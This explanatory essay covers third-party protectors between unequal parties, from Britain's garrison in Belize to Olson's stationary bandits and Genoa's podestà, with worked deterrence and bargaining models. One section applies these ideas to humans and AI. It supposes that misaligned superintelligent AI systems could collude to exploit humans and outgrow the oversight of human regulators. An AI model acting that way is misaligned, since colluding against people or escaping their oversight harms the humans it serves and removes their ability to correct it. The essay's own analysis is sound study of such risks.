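# Third-Party Protectors Between Unequal Parties, and Whether They Could Work for Humans and AI

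## What a protector is, and why unequal parties may need one

A third-party protector is a person, group or institution that makes it harder or riskier for a strong party to attack or exploit a weak one. The strong party is the one that could take more from the other, or do it more harm, by force. Rulers have played this role between landlords and peasants, foreign armies between large and small states, dominant animals between members of their group, and regulators between companies and their customers. Political scientists, economists and biologists study when such protectors appear and what makes them effective. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether a similar arrangement could keep the peace between humans and AI systems that are more capable than humans.

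Belize, a small Central American country, had a protector of this kind for decades. Its neighbour Guatemala claims about 11,030 square kilometres of its land (Infobae, *La Corte Internacional de Justicia fija las audiencias orales*, 2026), nearly half the total, as well as islets and stretches of sea. Guatemala gave up the land in an 1859 treaty in return for a British-built route to the sea, but Britain never built the route, and in 1946 Guatemala declared the treaty void. Belize could not have held off an invasion by itself. Its defence force first paraded in January 1978, with 60 men (Phillips, *The Military of Belize*). Britain, the colonial power, had kept a garrison there since 1948. When talks broke down in October 1975 and Guatemalan troops massed on the border, Britain reinforced the garrison and then sent six Harrier jets, which it withdrew once it judged that the threat had diminished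 (RAF Museum, *British Military Aviation in 1975*). Guatemalan troops massed again in mid-1977 but again did not invade. Belize became independent in 1981 with British soldiers still there. Guatemala recognised it in 1991, and the garrison left three or four years later.

It is hard to say how much of this the garrison caused. In June 1975 the American embassy in Guatemala City suggested that the British might be exaggerating Guatemala's capabilities and intentions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Guatemala and Belize*. That November Washington warned London that the reinforcements would increase the pressure inside Guatemala to attack, according to the department's *Telegram 262111 From the Department of State*. When no attack comes, it is hard to tell whether one was ever planned, and this problem affects most of the evidence on protectors.

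### The deterrence condition

A protector works by changing the strong party's expected gain from an attack. Let V be the prize, meaning what an attack would on average add to what the strong party already has in peacetime. Let C be the cost of fighting the weak party, q the probability that the protector intervenes, and L the loss that its intervention would inflict. An attack pays only if

V > C + qL.

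Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the strong party, and it would lose 20 in the fighting. Without a protector, it gains 80 by attacking. If a protector could inflict a further loss of 200, the strong party should expect a net loss from attacking once the probability of intervention passes 40 percent, because 20 + 0.4 × 200 = 100. A protector that could inflict a loss of only 60 would not deter the attack even if it were certain to intervene, because 20 + 60 is less than 100.

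The q that matters is the strong party's own estimate, so vague promises are a poor deterrent. Margaret Thatcher's government had pledged to keep the garrison in independent Belize for "an appropriate period of time" and then refused to explain the phrase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Colony Fears Guatemala*. The Belizean prime minister wanted something more definite. But the soldiers' presence provided much of the deterrence, since any invader would have had to fight them.

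All of these quantities can change. If the strong party grows until it loses only 5 by fighting, and the protector can inflict only 90 more, the right-hand side is at most 95, and the strong party gains by attacking even if the protector is certain to intervene. The condition also assumes that the strong party weighs its gains and losses correctly and bears them itself. Leaders who misjudge the odds, or who send others to die, may attack even when the expected losses exceed the gains.

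### Protectors, mediators, guarantors, allies and regulators

A mediator helps two sides reach an agreement but does not enforce it. It may find a peace that both prefer, but it does not change what either side would lose by attacking. The Organization of American States, the regional body for the Americas, now mediates between Belize and Guatemala. It has an office near the border, where it hosts the two foreign ministers and verifies incidents between their soldiers, as described in The San Pedro Sun's *Belize and Guatemala Foreign Ministers meet at the OAS office* (2026). In 1975 the American embassy in Guatemala advised that formal mediation would serve no purpose unless Britain found concessions to offer. The embassy also doubted that even active American opposition would stop an invasion if the Guatemalans felt they had no other option, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram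 5215 From the Embassy in Guatemala to the Department of State*.

A guarantor is a protector that has promised in advance to enforce a particular agreement. Belize may soon want one. The two countries have submitted the claim to the International Court of Justice, which will hold hearings in February 2027 and whose judgment will bind both. Guatemala's foreign minister has said that his country will comply. The court has no troops, however, and Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, is already gathering foreign support to make sure that Guatemala respects the ruling, according to Bennett (2026), in *Will Belize Rely on Allies for Guatemala to Respect ICJ Ruling?*

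An ally fights on one side, usually in exchange for help in its own quarrels, and may support its partner even when the partner is the aggressor. An ally of the weak party can also be its protector, but a protector has done its job if nobody attacks and it never has to fight. A regulator writes rules in advance for a whole class of parties, inspects them and penalises breaches. It is a protector when its penalties are heavy and likely enough to make abusing the weak unprofitable.

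### Why bargains are possible, and why they fail

Fighting destroys things, so two rational parties should nearly always be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each player ($50 − $20), so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. More generally, suppose one side would win with probability p, and war would cost that side c₁ and its opponent c₂, as fractions of the prize. Any share for that side between p − c₁ and p + c₂ then leaves both better off than fighting. The result assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure thing with the same average payoff.

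When the players are unequal, they can still reach a deal, but it may be very bad for the weak party. If the strong party would win nine times in ten, war is worth $70 to it and minus $10 to the weak party. The strong party will accept nothing below $70, and the weak party might settle for next to nothing. Peace on these terms needs no protector, but it may be hard to tell from plunder. Now suppose that a protector would intervene with probability one half and inflict a loss of $100 on the strong party, for an expected loss of $50. War is then worth only $20 to the strong party (90 − 20 − 50), and the weak party can hold out for as much as $80. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails. By worsening the strong party's disagreement point, a protector can improve the terms of peace for the weak party even when nobody is considering war.

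Fearon gives private information as one reason people fight even when a deal is always available. If each player is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Talking may not resolve this, because both have a reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not simply tell Russia how good its forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe it and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled the plan. Fearon counts the intentions of other states among the facts that one side may know and the other may not, so doubts about whether a protector will come can also lead to war.

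Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it could later gain by breaking it. His example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a truce to a duel. Without an effective sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the truce. Repeated dealings do not help, because the first betrayal would leave the victim dead and unable to retaliate.

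The problem is worst when power is shifting. Suppose a stake is worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years. The strong party would win a war this year with probability 0.6 and a later war with probability 0.9. Each side would lose 50 by fighting, and the winner would take all of the stake's remaining value.

- War now is worth 550 to the strong party (0.6 × 1,000 − 50) and 350 to the weak party.
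- A permanent 60–40 split is worth 600 and 400. Both sides prefer it to war now.
- Next year, however, the strong party could get 760 by fighting (0.9 × 900 − 50), while the split would leave it only 540.

So the strong party will demand at least 760 of the remaining 900, whatever it said before, leaving the weak party at most 140. Even if the strong party also gives it all of this year's 100, the weak party gets 240, less than the 350 it expects from fighting now. It therefore attacks, and both sides lose a settlement they wanted. Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will later have to accept, and need not fear a later attack at all. A weak party that cannot fight has to accept that peace anyway.

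Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized this into a test. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could secure by force. In the example, the strong party's fighting value rises by 210 (from 550 to 760), but the surplus is only 100 (1,000 less 550 and 350). Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over territory that is a source of military strength, and in wars over first-strike advantages, where a side that forgoes its chance to strike first gives that advantage to the other.

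A guarantor could save the deal. By attacking next year, the strong party would add 270 to its share on average (0.9 × 900, less 540) but lose 50 in the attack, for a net gain of 220. An expected penalty above 220 would therefore hold it to the 60–40 split. If the guarantor had an even chance of acting, it would have to be able to inflict a loss of more than 440.

The remedy depends on which of the two problems the sides have. A trusted inspector or mediator may be enough when they misjudge each other. Powell doubts that misjudgement explains long wars, because the fighters have had years to learn each other's strength. When the problem is commitment, the sides can fight even though they know everything, as in the example above, and better information can even hasten the attack.

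### Who restrains the protector

A protector strong enough to restrain the stronger party can usually exploit the weaker one too. Britain bargained with Belizean land in these years, though it did not plunder Belize. In 1977 it proposed to let Guatemala have the territory south of the Moho River in return for Belizean independence, and President Carter's national security adviser urged Carter to press the Guatemalan president to accept (Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). In March 1981, when Britain and Guatemala reached an agreement that opened the way to independence, violent demonstrations broke out in Belize. Phillips explains that people there felt Britain had paid too little attention to their security.

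Appointing a second protector to watch the first creates the same problem with the second. Societies have tried other ways to limit the danger. Medieval Genoa, for instance, hired an outsider as its podestà for a short term. The danger is also smaller when the protector's leverage (the harm it can inflict or the thing it can withhold) works only against the strong party. For example, a country can threaten to stop buying the strong party's exports without acquiring the means to invade anyone.

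A protector that keeps the weak party safe therefore has to meet four requirements:

1. It must be able to detect abuse.
2. It must be able to impose a sufficient cost on the strong party.
3. It must have a reason to do so.
4. It must not gain more by collusion, that is, by an agreement with the strong party at the weak party's expense.

Detection and motive both affect q in the deterrence condition, since a protector will not act on what it cannot see or does not care about. Its ability to impose a loss on the attacker determines L. Collusion can reduce the whole right-hand side to zero. In the opening example, the attack was worth 80 to the strong party if no protector intervened, so the strong party could offer a protector up to 80 to stand aside. It could therefore bribe any protector that values its role at less than 80.

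Britain was well placed to detect a threat to Belize, because an army massing on a border is hard to hide, and its force was adequate. Its motive was weaker. Britain had few material interests there and had wanted to leave for decades, according to *Getting Out of Belize* (2018), a history based on declassified British files. Belize's foreign minister told the Los Angeles Times, "It seems everybody wants the British to stay except the British themselves." Britain stayed because it could not rule out an attack and because Belize could not proceed to independence without continued protection. According to the Library of Congress's *Relations with Britain*, the garrison cost an estimated $18 million a year more than keeping the same troops at home, but it also gave them jungle training and Britain a presence in the region.

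### What is unusual about humans and AI

Guatemala was the strong party throughout, but the balance of power between humans and AI may reverse. Humans hold most of the power today because people own the computers on which AI systems run, and developers can retrain, restrict or switch off a system. The worry is that AI may reach superintelligence, meaning that it becomes far more capable than humans at nearly every task, and that some of these systems may be misaligned, pursuing goals that their developers or users did not intend.

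This resembles the two-period example, but with an even larger shift in power. An AI system that expects to become much more powerful may be unable to make a believable promise about how it will treat people afterwards, and people who expect to lose power have a reason to act while they still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to rival states and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to dealings among AI systems and between AI systems and humans, where a lack of credible commitments can prevent gains that both sides want. It also notes that software is easy to copy. The strong party might therefore be millions of copies of one system,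 or it might be many different systems with conflicting aims, and a protector would face a different task in each case.

Because of the reversal, humans can design their protector while they are still the strong party, an advantage few weak parties in history have had. But the arrangement would have to keep working after humans had lost the power to repair it.

People disagree about three questions. The first is whether a protector will keep protecting the weak once it no longer needs them. Optimists can point to institutions that go on protecting people who have little to offer in return, while pessimists expect a protector's motive to fade once human labour and cooperation are worth nothing to it. The second is whether powerful AIs would restrain one another for the sake of humans. They might, if an AI willing to prey on humans seemed likely to turn on other AIs next. But they might also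 find it easier to exploit humans together and share the gains. The third is whether human institutions, such as regulators and auditors, can do the protecting themselves. That depends on whether they could still detect abuse by systems more capable than their inspectors, and still impose penalties large enough to affect those systems' behaviour.

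## Protectors who live off the people they protect

Britain took little from Belize and spent years looking for a way to leave. A ruler that taxes its subjects has a stronger reason to stay, because anyone who robs or kills them also reduces the ruler's income. The ruler will pay for soldiers and courts even if it cares nothing for the people they guard. On this view, protection is a business, which explains why lords guarded peasants and why some shopkeepers pay gangsters who actually keep other thieves away.

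### Why a bandit might settle down

The economist Mancur Olson came to this idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords like Feng taxed heavily and kept much of the money, but most people in Feng's territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits he suppressed, including the army of a raider called White Wolf. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why people would prefer a thief who stayed and kept taking from them to one who soon moved on.

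Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next gang would only take it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A stationary bandit settles in one place, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share. His subjects then have a reason to plant and build, and he collects more from part of a large harvest than he could by stealing all of a small one. Olson thought that government in large societies normally began this way rather than by agreement. In a population of a million, each person would bear the full burden of whatever they did for public order and get about a millionth of the benefit.

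Olson called the ruler's stake in its subjects' output an encompassing interest. Suppose a ruler collects a third of whatever its subjects earn. A patrol that costs 10 and raises their output by 40 brings the ruler about 13, so the ruler pays for it. A bridge that costs 10 and raises output by 25 is also worth building, but it would bring the ruler only about 8, so the ruler won't build it. The ruler spends on public goods only as long as each extra dollar adds at least three dollars to its subjects' output.

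The same stake limits the tax. Above a certain rate, people work so much less that revenue falls, so a rational ruler stops there. If that rate is one third, the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. The ruler would have collected a third of that income, so it loses one dollar in other revenue and breaks even. It still takes as much as it can, and holds back only because a higher rate would bring in less.

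In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), McGuire and Olson compared an autocrat with a majority that votes itself other people's money. They proved that a majority that earns market income always takes less than an autocrat would, because it also loses earnings when taxes discourage work. In Olson's example, a majority that earns a third of the country's market income would lose two dollars for the last dollar it collected at the autocrat's rate. A majority with a large enough share of market income would redistribute nothing to itself and provide the ideal level of public goods.

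### When restraint pays

Suppose people produce 100 a year if the ruler takes half, but produce nothing more once it has seized everything. Seizure pays 100 once. Restraint pays 50 this year and 50 in every later year. Let b be the weight that the ruler puts on next year's income relative to this year's. Restraint is then worth

50 + 50b + 50b² + … = 50/(1 − b),

which is more than 100 only if b exceeds 0.5. A ruler with a b of 0.9 values restraint at 500 and keeps to its half. A ruler with a b of 0.4 values it at 83 and takes everything.

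b depends on the ruler's chance of staying in power as well as its patience. A ruler may value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, but if it has only an even chance of still being in power, its b is 0.45 and it will plunder. Stored wealth makes plunder more tempting. If the people also own herds and buildings worth 200, seizure yields 300, and b has to exceed about 0.83. A low tax also raises the b required, because the ruler has less future income to lose. Without the stored wealth, a ruler who takes only 20 a year still needs a b above 0.8.

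Olson similarly argued that a ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. A ruler with no stake in the future is a roving bandit again. He thought this gave subjects a reason to wish their king a long life, and to accept his son as heir even though the son was very unlikely to be the best candidate. Promises do not solve the problem, because an absolute ruler can overrule any judge who tries to enforce them. This is the same commitment problem, now between the protector and the protected. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property.

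The example also shows when such a protector is hard to bribe. A gang that wanted to sack the territory could offer the ruler at most the 100 it would carry off. A ruler with a b of 0.9 would refuse, since accepting would mean giving up 500, while a ruler with a b of 0.4 would accept anything above 83.

All of this assumes that production stops after a seizure, which gives the producers their leverage. A ruler who could get the same output without them would have no reason for restraint, whatever the value of b.

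Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have behaved much as Olson's theory predicts. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) examines what they did when demand for coltan and gold jumped. Coltan ore is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the coltan mines, set up illegal customs posts and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so they settled in the villages where people spent their gold income, and introduced mining permits, taxes and administrations. People were better off with a settled armed group, whether it came from a militia or the Congolese army.

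*On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, examines what happened when the bandits lost their future income. By 2009, bandits were taxing, administering and protecting remote villages. An international military operation then made regular taxation there permanently impossible, and the same bandits turned to violent plunder. In the example's terms, the operation cut b to nearly zero but left the bandits able to seize what they wanted. The working-paper version, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, reports that plunder did not follow when the government negotiated with the rebels instead, although negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy. Weakening a predatory protector can therefore hurt the people under it, unless someone also removes its power to plunder or takes over guarding them.

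The theory assumes that rulers want revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits who did not behave like profit-maximizers. Olson partly answered this by arguing that dictators also want armies and prestige, which consumed much of the Soviet Union's output. A ruler who wants an army still needs productive subjects. But a ruler who wants to destroy a class of people, or to remake society whatever the consequences, may accept losing tax revenue even when expecting to rule for decades.

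### States and mafias as protection rackets

Olson's bandit protects people from a danger that already exists, but a protector can also create the danger. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. He argued that many governments fit this definition because they provoke or invent foreign threats, and because their own troops and tax collectors are often the greatest danger their subjects face. *On the origins of the state* (Sanchez de la Sierra, 2017) cites Tilly's 1985 essay alongside Olson's work for the view that states began as protection rackets.

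In Tilly's account, the states of Europe grew out of war without anyone planning them. A lord who won a war needed men, food and money for the next one. To collect them he needed tax officials, record-keepers and courts. He also had to disarm local magnates, who might otherwise keep the revenue or lead a revolt. Richelieu, chief minister of Louis XIII, began disarming magnates in France in the 1620s, and the king's forces destroyed the castles of rebel lords. Each of these efforts left an organization behind, and over time the organizations became a state. War also left debts. The French crown borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522, and by 1715 it owed about 3 billion, or some eighteen years of royal revenue.

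Tilly argued that where ordinary people strongly resisted taxation, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. He said that his essay offered few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name. Even if he was right about how rulers behaved, their subjects would not necessarily have been safer without them.

Private organizations have sold protection too. *The Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta 1993) describes the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells it. Among other things, the mafia sells a guarantee that deals will go through, which is valuable where people trust one another very little. For instance, a butcher who fears that a farmer will sell him a sick cow might pay a mafioso to vouch for the sale. Bandiera notes that Gambetta and Leopoldo Franchetti, who investigated Sicily in the 1870s, both traced the business to landowners who needed protection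 from raiders when the state provided none. Both also stressed that the division of large estates broke up the feudal lords' private armies, leaving more men with protection to sell.

A mafia sells protection, so it needs customers who are still afraid, unlike Olson's ruler, who collects a share of output and gains when subjects feel safe enough to invest. The mafia will stop a thief who robs a paying client, but it loses business if people come to trust one another or the police, so it may prefer to leave some of the danger in place.

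### Who gets the gains from protection

Protection can increase the harvest without leaving the peasants any better off. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models who gets the gain. Some writers on superintelligence have since borrowed from work of this kind. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas, 2011) puts the model into simple numbers, which are easiest to follow with a population of 1,000.

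At first there is no protector, and each of 1,000 people chooses to be a peasant or a bandit. A peasant who spends a fraction x of the day guarding food and the rest producing it makes 1 − x and keeps a fraction x of that, or x(1 − x). The best choice is x = ½, which leaves the peasant with 0.25. Bandits take the rest. People switch occupations until peasants and bandits end up with the same amount, which happens when there are 500 of each. Total output is then 250, compared with 1,000 if everyone farmed full time and nobody stole.

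Shared defences such as patrols and watchtowers achieve more than the same effort spent separately. In the model, they protect a share of everyone's output equal to the square root of the average contribution, so if each peasant gives a quarter of the day, half of the output is safe. In a self-governing group of peasants who cooperate perfectly, each member spends a quarter of the day on shared defence and an eighth guarding privately, and takes home about 0.39. Ordinary people do better under this arrangement than under any other in the model.

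The difficulty is that contributions are voluntary. In a group of ten, a member who spends an extra hour on patrol gives up the whole hour but gets only a tenth of the benefit. When members act in their own interest, each ends up with about 0.35 in a group of two, 0.27 in a group of ten, and hardly more than 0.25 in a group of a hundred. Self-governing groups therefore stay as small as shared defence allows.

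Now suppose a single lord hires guards and demands tribute. He does best with 200 guards and 800 peasants, which is enough to end banditry and raise total output to 400. But the lord can turn his guards on the peasants, and he cannot bind himself not to. So the peasants still spend half of each day guarding their output, now against him, and still end up with 0.25 each. The guards earn the same, and the lord keeps all of the extra 150. The peasants' income stays the same because their disagreement point, which is what they could keep by force, has not changed.

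Peasants fare worse if the lord is better at taking things than the bandits were. In one variant, a peasant who spends a fraction x of the day on guard keeps only x² of the output. Each peasant ends up with about 0.15, even though there are no bandits and total output is 300. The lord's profit rises only from 150 to about 152, while everyone else loses two-fifths of their income. Konrad and Skaperdas used this result to argue against McGuire and Olson. If the lord also needs an elite corps of more than a sixth of the population to stay in control, total output falls below its level under anarchy.

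A profit of 150 attracts rivals. Once there are several lords, each has to hire warriors as well as guards, both to hold on to his own peasants and to capture his neighbours'. Suppose that each lord ends up with peasants in proportion to his warriors. Skaperdas's formulas then give these results:

| Protectors | Peasants | Guards | Warriors | Bandits | Total output | Lords' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
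| None | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 250 | – |
| One lord | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 150 |
| Two lords | 571 | 143 | 286 | 0 | 286 | 36 |
| Three lords | 522 | 130 | 348 | 0 | 261 | 11 |
| Four lords | 500 | 125 | 375 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

Peasants, guards, warriors and bandits all get 0.25 in every row. An extra warrior enlarges his lord's territory only by shrinking another lord's, so each lord gains by hiring warriors but the lords as a group do not. New lords keep arriving until there is no profit left. By then, fighting or preparing to fight one another has used up everything the lords saved through shared protection. If the lords are also better than bandits at taking things, people are worse off than they would be with no state.

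Peasants who leave the lords to govern themselves have to defend their village against any lords nearby. With two lords nearby, they would have to spend half their time on war, and with four lords, three quarters. Even if villagers facing two lords cooperated perfectly in their remaining time, each would end up with at most about 0.14, compared with 0.25 under a lord. Konrad and Skaperdas found no case in which self-government could last among lords, but they tested only one set of formulas and did not rule out that it could last under others. Skaperdas later suggested two conditions that might help. The Italian city-states of the late Middle Ages were small but productive enough to support their own defence. The early cities of Sumer may have survived because armies of the time were not very good at conquest.

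Caring about the future makes Olson's bandit gentler with his subjects, but it may make him more aggressive towards other lords. Skaperdas points out that the winner of a war keeps the land and its taxes, and the loser may disappear. The more a lord cares about the future, the more such a victory is worth to him.

### When competition helps the protected

Competition usually helps customers, and many people expect it to improve protection too, because rulers who might lose their subjects should tax less and guard better. Libertarian anarchists go furthest and would replace the state with private defence agencies like those the economist Murray Rothbard proposed. *Should We Love or Loathe the Mafia?*, a Mises Daily review of Gambetta's book, rejects Gambetta's comparison of the mafia with such agencies.

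Whether the expectation is right depends on how a protector gains people. If peasants can leave, lords have to attract them with lower taxes and better protection. Otherwise, a lord gains peasants by defeating whoever holds them, whatever the peasants want. If the lords in the model had to bid for peasants and honour their bids, and could not raid one another, they would have no use for warriors, and bidding would drive their profits towards zero. Total output would be at least 400, or 0.40 per person, compared with 0.25 when four lords fight over territory.

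Konrad and Skaperdas think that rulers have more often competed by fighting over people than by attracting them. From Mesopotamia to feudal Europe, serfs could not leave the land and free peasants had few alternatives. A change of ruler did not change how much the peasants could keep. Konrad and Skaperdas accept that governments today often compete for people who can move, and that some economic historians credit such competition with a part in the rise of the West. But they note that even liberal states have used barbed wire and passport controls to keep their citizens in.

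Wealth is often easier to move than people. Olson observed that people move capital out of dictatorships and into stable democracies, even when it earns only a modest return there. A ruler who wants to keep that capital has to treat its owners better than people who own only a field. Hiding wealth can also protect its owners, though the Congolese armed groups got around this by taxing gold income where people spent it.

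The right to move does little good if a protector can break its promises to the people who come. A lord might offer a low tax, wait until the new arrivals have built houses and planted orchards, and then raise it. They can hold him to his offer if they can easily leave again. Otherwise somebody else has to enforce it. Skaperdas gives the example of Brinks, an American security company. Its customers can hire armed guards without fear of extortion because they can sue the company, and the state enforces the courts' rulings. The same state would stop Brinks from raiding a competitor's clients. So when people recommend competing protectors, the price competition they have in mind usually takes place under a stronger protector.

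Protectors can also agree to stop competing. *From Wild West to the Godfather* describes the Sicilian mafia, the Japanese yakuza and Russian gangs as coalitions of enforcers. If the four lords in the model made a lasting truce and dismissed their warriors, total output could return to 400, and the lords would keep the extra 150. A peasant would still get 0.25, because peace among the lords does not change how much a peasant can withhold from any one lord.

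## Protectors who hold the balance between rival factions

A lord strong enough to keep bandits away can also rob his peasants. A weaker protector would be less dangerous, and it might still keep the peace between two rivals if they are so evenly matched that whichever side it joins will win. Genoa tried this starting in 1194, when it brought in an outsider, called a podestà, to govern the city and keep the peace between two feuding clans.

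The economic historian Avner Greif has made the most detailed study of the case. *On the Political Foundations of the Late Medieval Commercial Revolution* (Greif 1994) treats Genoa's political institutions as self-enforcing agreements, which last only as long as everyone involved does better by keeping them. A later and fuller account, *Building a State*, explains why a fairly weak outsider could keep the peace when the clans could not do so by themselves.

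### Why the clans needed an outsider

Genoa had no ruler when its citizens formed a self-governing commune shortly after 1096 and elected consuls to run it. Clans held most of the military power, above all the Maneciano and the Carmadino. Either might have tried to seize the city, but each feared the other's soldiers and the loss of loot from their joint piracy, which a war would have ended.

This kept the peace for half a century, but it also gave the clans a reason to avoid getting richer. Genoese merchants needed privileges abroad, such as lower customs duties and their own quarters in foreign ports, and the clans could win these only by acting together. Each new privilege made control of Genoa more valuable. It also reduced the loot from piracy, because the Genoese did not raid places that had granted them privileges. Both clans therefore had to spend more on arms to deter each other.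 If a privilege would bring a clan 10 a year but force it to spend 12 more on soldiers, the clan would be better off without it, even if the city as a whole would gain.

Pisa, a rival to the south, had no such problem, because a single clan dominated it. Its population was at most 60 percent of Genoa's, yet by 1154 it had privileges from Byzantium to Spain. Genoa had far fewer, and apparently none in Byzantium, Egypt, Sicily or North Africa. Two cities are a small sample, but Greif argues that neither location nor size can explain the difference.

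A common enemy brought the clans together for a time. In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to reimpose imperial control over the cities of northern Italy. A clan that seized Genoa might have to defend it against him, so both clans had less to gain from trying. Members of both clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years, and by 1162 Genoa had gained privileges in all the main trading centres around the Mediterranean. In 1164, civil war in Germany and a league of hostile Italian cities kept the emperor busy. The clans no longer had a common enemy, and they had a much richer city to fight over. They fought mainly in 1164–69 and 1189–94.

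### The terms of the office

In 1194 another emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadino refused to contribute, withdrew from the commune and threatened to set up a rival one. Henry's agent then proposed that an imperial podestà rule the city, and both clans accepted. When the first podestà died on the campaign, the Genoese named a successor without consulting Henry. He threatened to treat them as rebels, but they went on choosing their own podestà.

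The podestà was military leader, judge and administrator, usually for one year. He was chosen by a council whose members came from different parts of the city, so that no clan could control the choice. He brought his own judges and a moderate number of soldiers. Genoa paid him generously, but only if no clan dominated the city at the end of his term. He had reason to expect payment, since a city that cheated one podestà would have had trouble hiring another good one.

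Other rules kept him apart from the Genoese. He and his relatives to the third degree could not socialise with them, marry, buy property or do business in the city. At first he moved his residence from quarter to quarter, because each clan dominated a particular part of Genoa. When his term ended, he had to stay fifteen days while auditors reviewed his conduct, and pay any fines before leaving. He and his soldiers then had to stay away for several years. After 1196, eight officials, one from each district, shared in the administration and helped supervise him.

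Historians disagree about why this worked. Vito Vitale thought the podestà was only a professional administrator, and that the gains from cooperation kept the clans at peace, though those gains had not done so under the consuls. Jacques Heers thought the podestà's soldiers imposed order. If so, it is hard to see why no podestà used them to make himself dictator. Greif argues that the podestà was too weak to rule Genoa but strong enough to decide a fight between the clans.

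### The clans' choice and the podestà's choice

Suppose a city has two clans of strength 6 and 4 and a podestà of strength 3, and at first that the larger force always wins. Without the podestà, the stronger clan can take the city. If he joins the weaker clan, the attacker faces a combined strength of 7 and loses. He cannot take the city himself, because either clan alone could beat him. But both clans have a reason to bribe him to join an attack, since with his help the stronger would win by 9 to 4 and the weaker by 7 to 6.

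Greif's first game starts after such a bribe has succeeded. The clan now controls the city and must decide how much to pay the podestà, who can accept the offer or fight the clan for control. Let p be the podestà's chance of winning that fight, G the value of the city to him and c the cost of fighting. Fighting is worth pG − c to him, so the clan will pay exactly that much, or nothing if pG − c is negative. The podestà can foresee this, so he will disregard any larger promise. If the larger force always wins, a podestà of strength 3 has no chance against either clan, and neither can credibly promise him anything.

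The commitment problem usually makes peace harder to keep, but here it helps the weak party, because the strong party cannot make a believable promise to reward the protector. The argument assumes that the clan rewards the podestà after the victory. If a clan paid him in advance, he could keep the money and defend the victim anyway. Marriage or a joint business could have made the clan's promise more believable, and Greif sees the rules against local ties as a way to prevent this.

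The second game starts earlier. One clan decides whether to attack, and the other decides whether to fight back. The podestà then opposes the attacker, stands aside or colludes. Let a be the attacker's chance of beating the victim and the podestà together, W the podestà's wage, and S the value of the victim's share of the city's present and future income. Peace lasts if three conditions hold:

1. The podestà does better by defending the victim than by colluding: (1 − a)W − c is at least as large as pG − c, and at least zero.
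2. The victim does better by fighting back than by giving in: (1 − a)S is at least c.
3. The attacker, expecting to face both of them, does better by keeping the peace.

The podestà defends the victim only if the victim also fights. Otherwise the podestà would face the attacker alone, so he takes whatever he can get from the attacker instead. A clan that could not fight would get no help from him.

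Real battles are uncertain, so suppose instead that each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength on the field. Sole control of Genoa is worth 100 to a clan and 30 to the podestà. Peace is worth 50 to each clan, fighting reduces each participant's payoff by 4, and a beaten attacker loses everything. The stronger clan will attack if it expects more than 50 from attacking.

| Podestà's strength | Stronger clan's expected payoff from attacking | Most it could credibly promise him | Lowest wage that prevents collusion |
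|---|---|---|---|
| No podestà | 56.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 50.5 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 33.5 | 11.0 | 24.0 |

A podestà of strength 1 is too weak to prevent the attack. One of strength 3 prevents it if his wage is at least 18.6, and the same wage is enough to stop him from colluding with the weaker clan. One of strength 6 is a better deterrent but needs a higher wage, because he could extract a larger reward from a clan he helped to power.

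### Growth and collapse

Genoa was at peace in 1195 for the first time in many years. According to Greif, its long-distance trade grew by about 3 percent a year between 1160 and 1191, and by at least 6 percent a year between 1191 and 1214. By 1314 trade was more than 46 times its 1160 level. Genoa's population grew by 230 percent between 1200 and 1300, while Venice's grew by about 50 percent.

This fits Greif's account, but other accounts could explain it too. Trade would probably have recovered after a civil war however the peace came about. The trade figures also imply that growth slowed to roughly 1.6 percent a year after 1214, so the fastest growth came soon after the war. Nobody knows the size of the podestà's guard precisely enough to check whether it met the conditions. As the model predicts, no podestà ever tried to seize the city, though the audits and short terms may also have helped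 prevent it.

The arrangement lasted until 1339, but it never ended the rivalry between the clans. A clan that fell behind would have been at the other's mercy, so both kept arming and fortifying their houses. Revenge killings happened even in churches, and some clans asked the pope for permission to build churches of their own. Merchants increasingly did business at home. One notary in the 1150s and 1160s drew up 88 percent of his overseas contracts in public places, while another in 1186 drew up 90 percent of his in private places. The podestà was paid to keep the clans balanced and had no incentive to disarm them.

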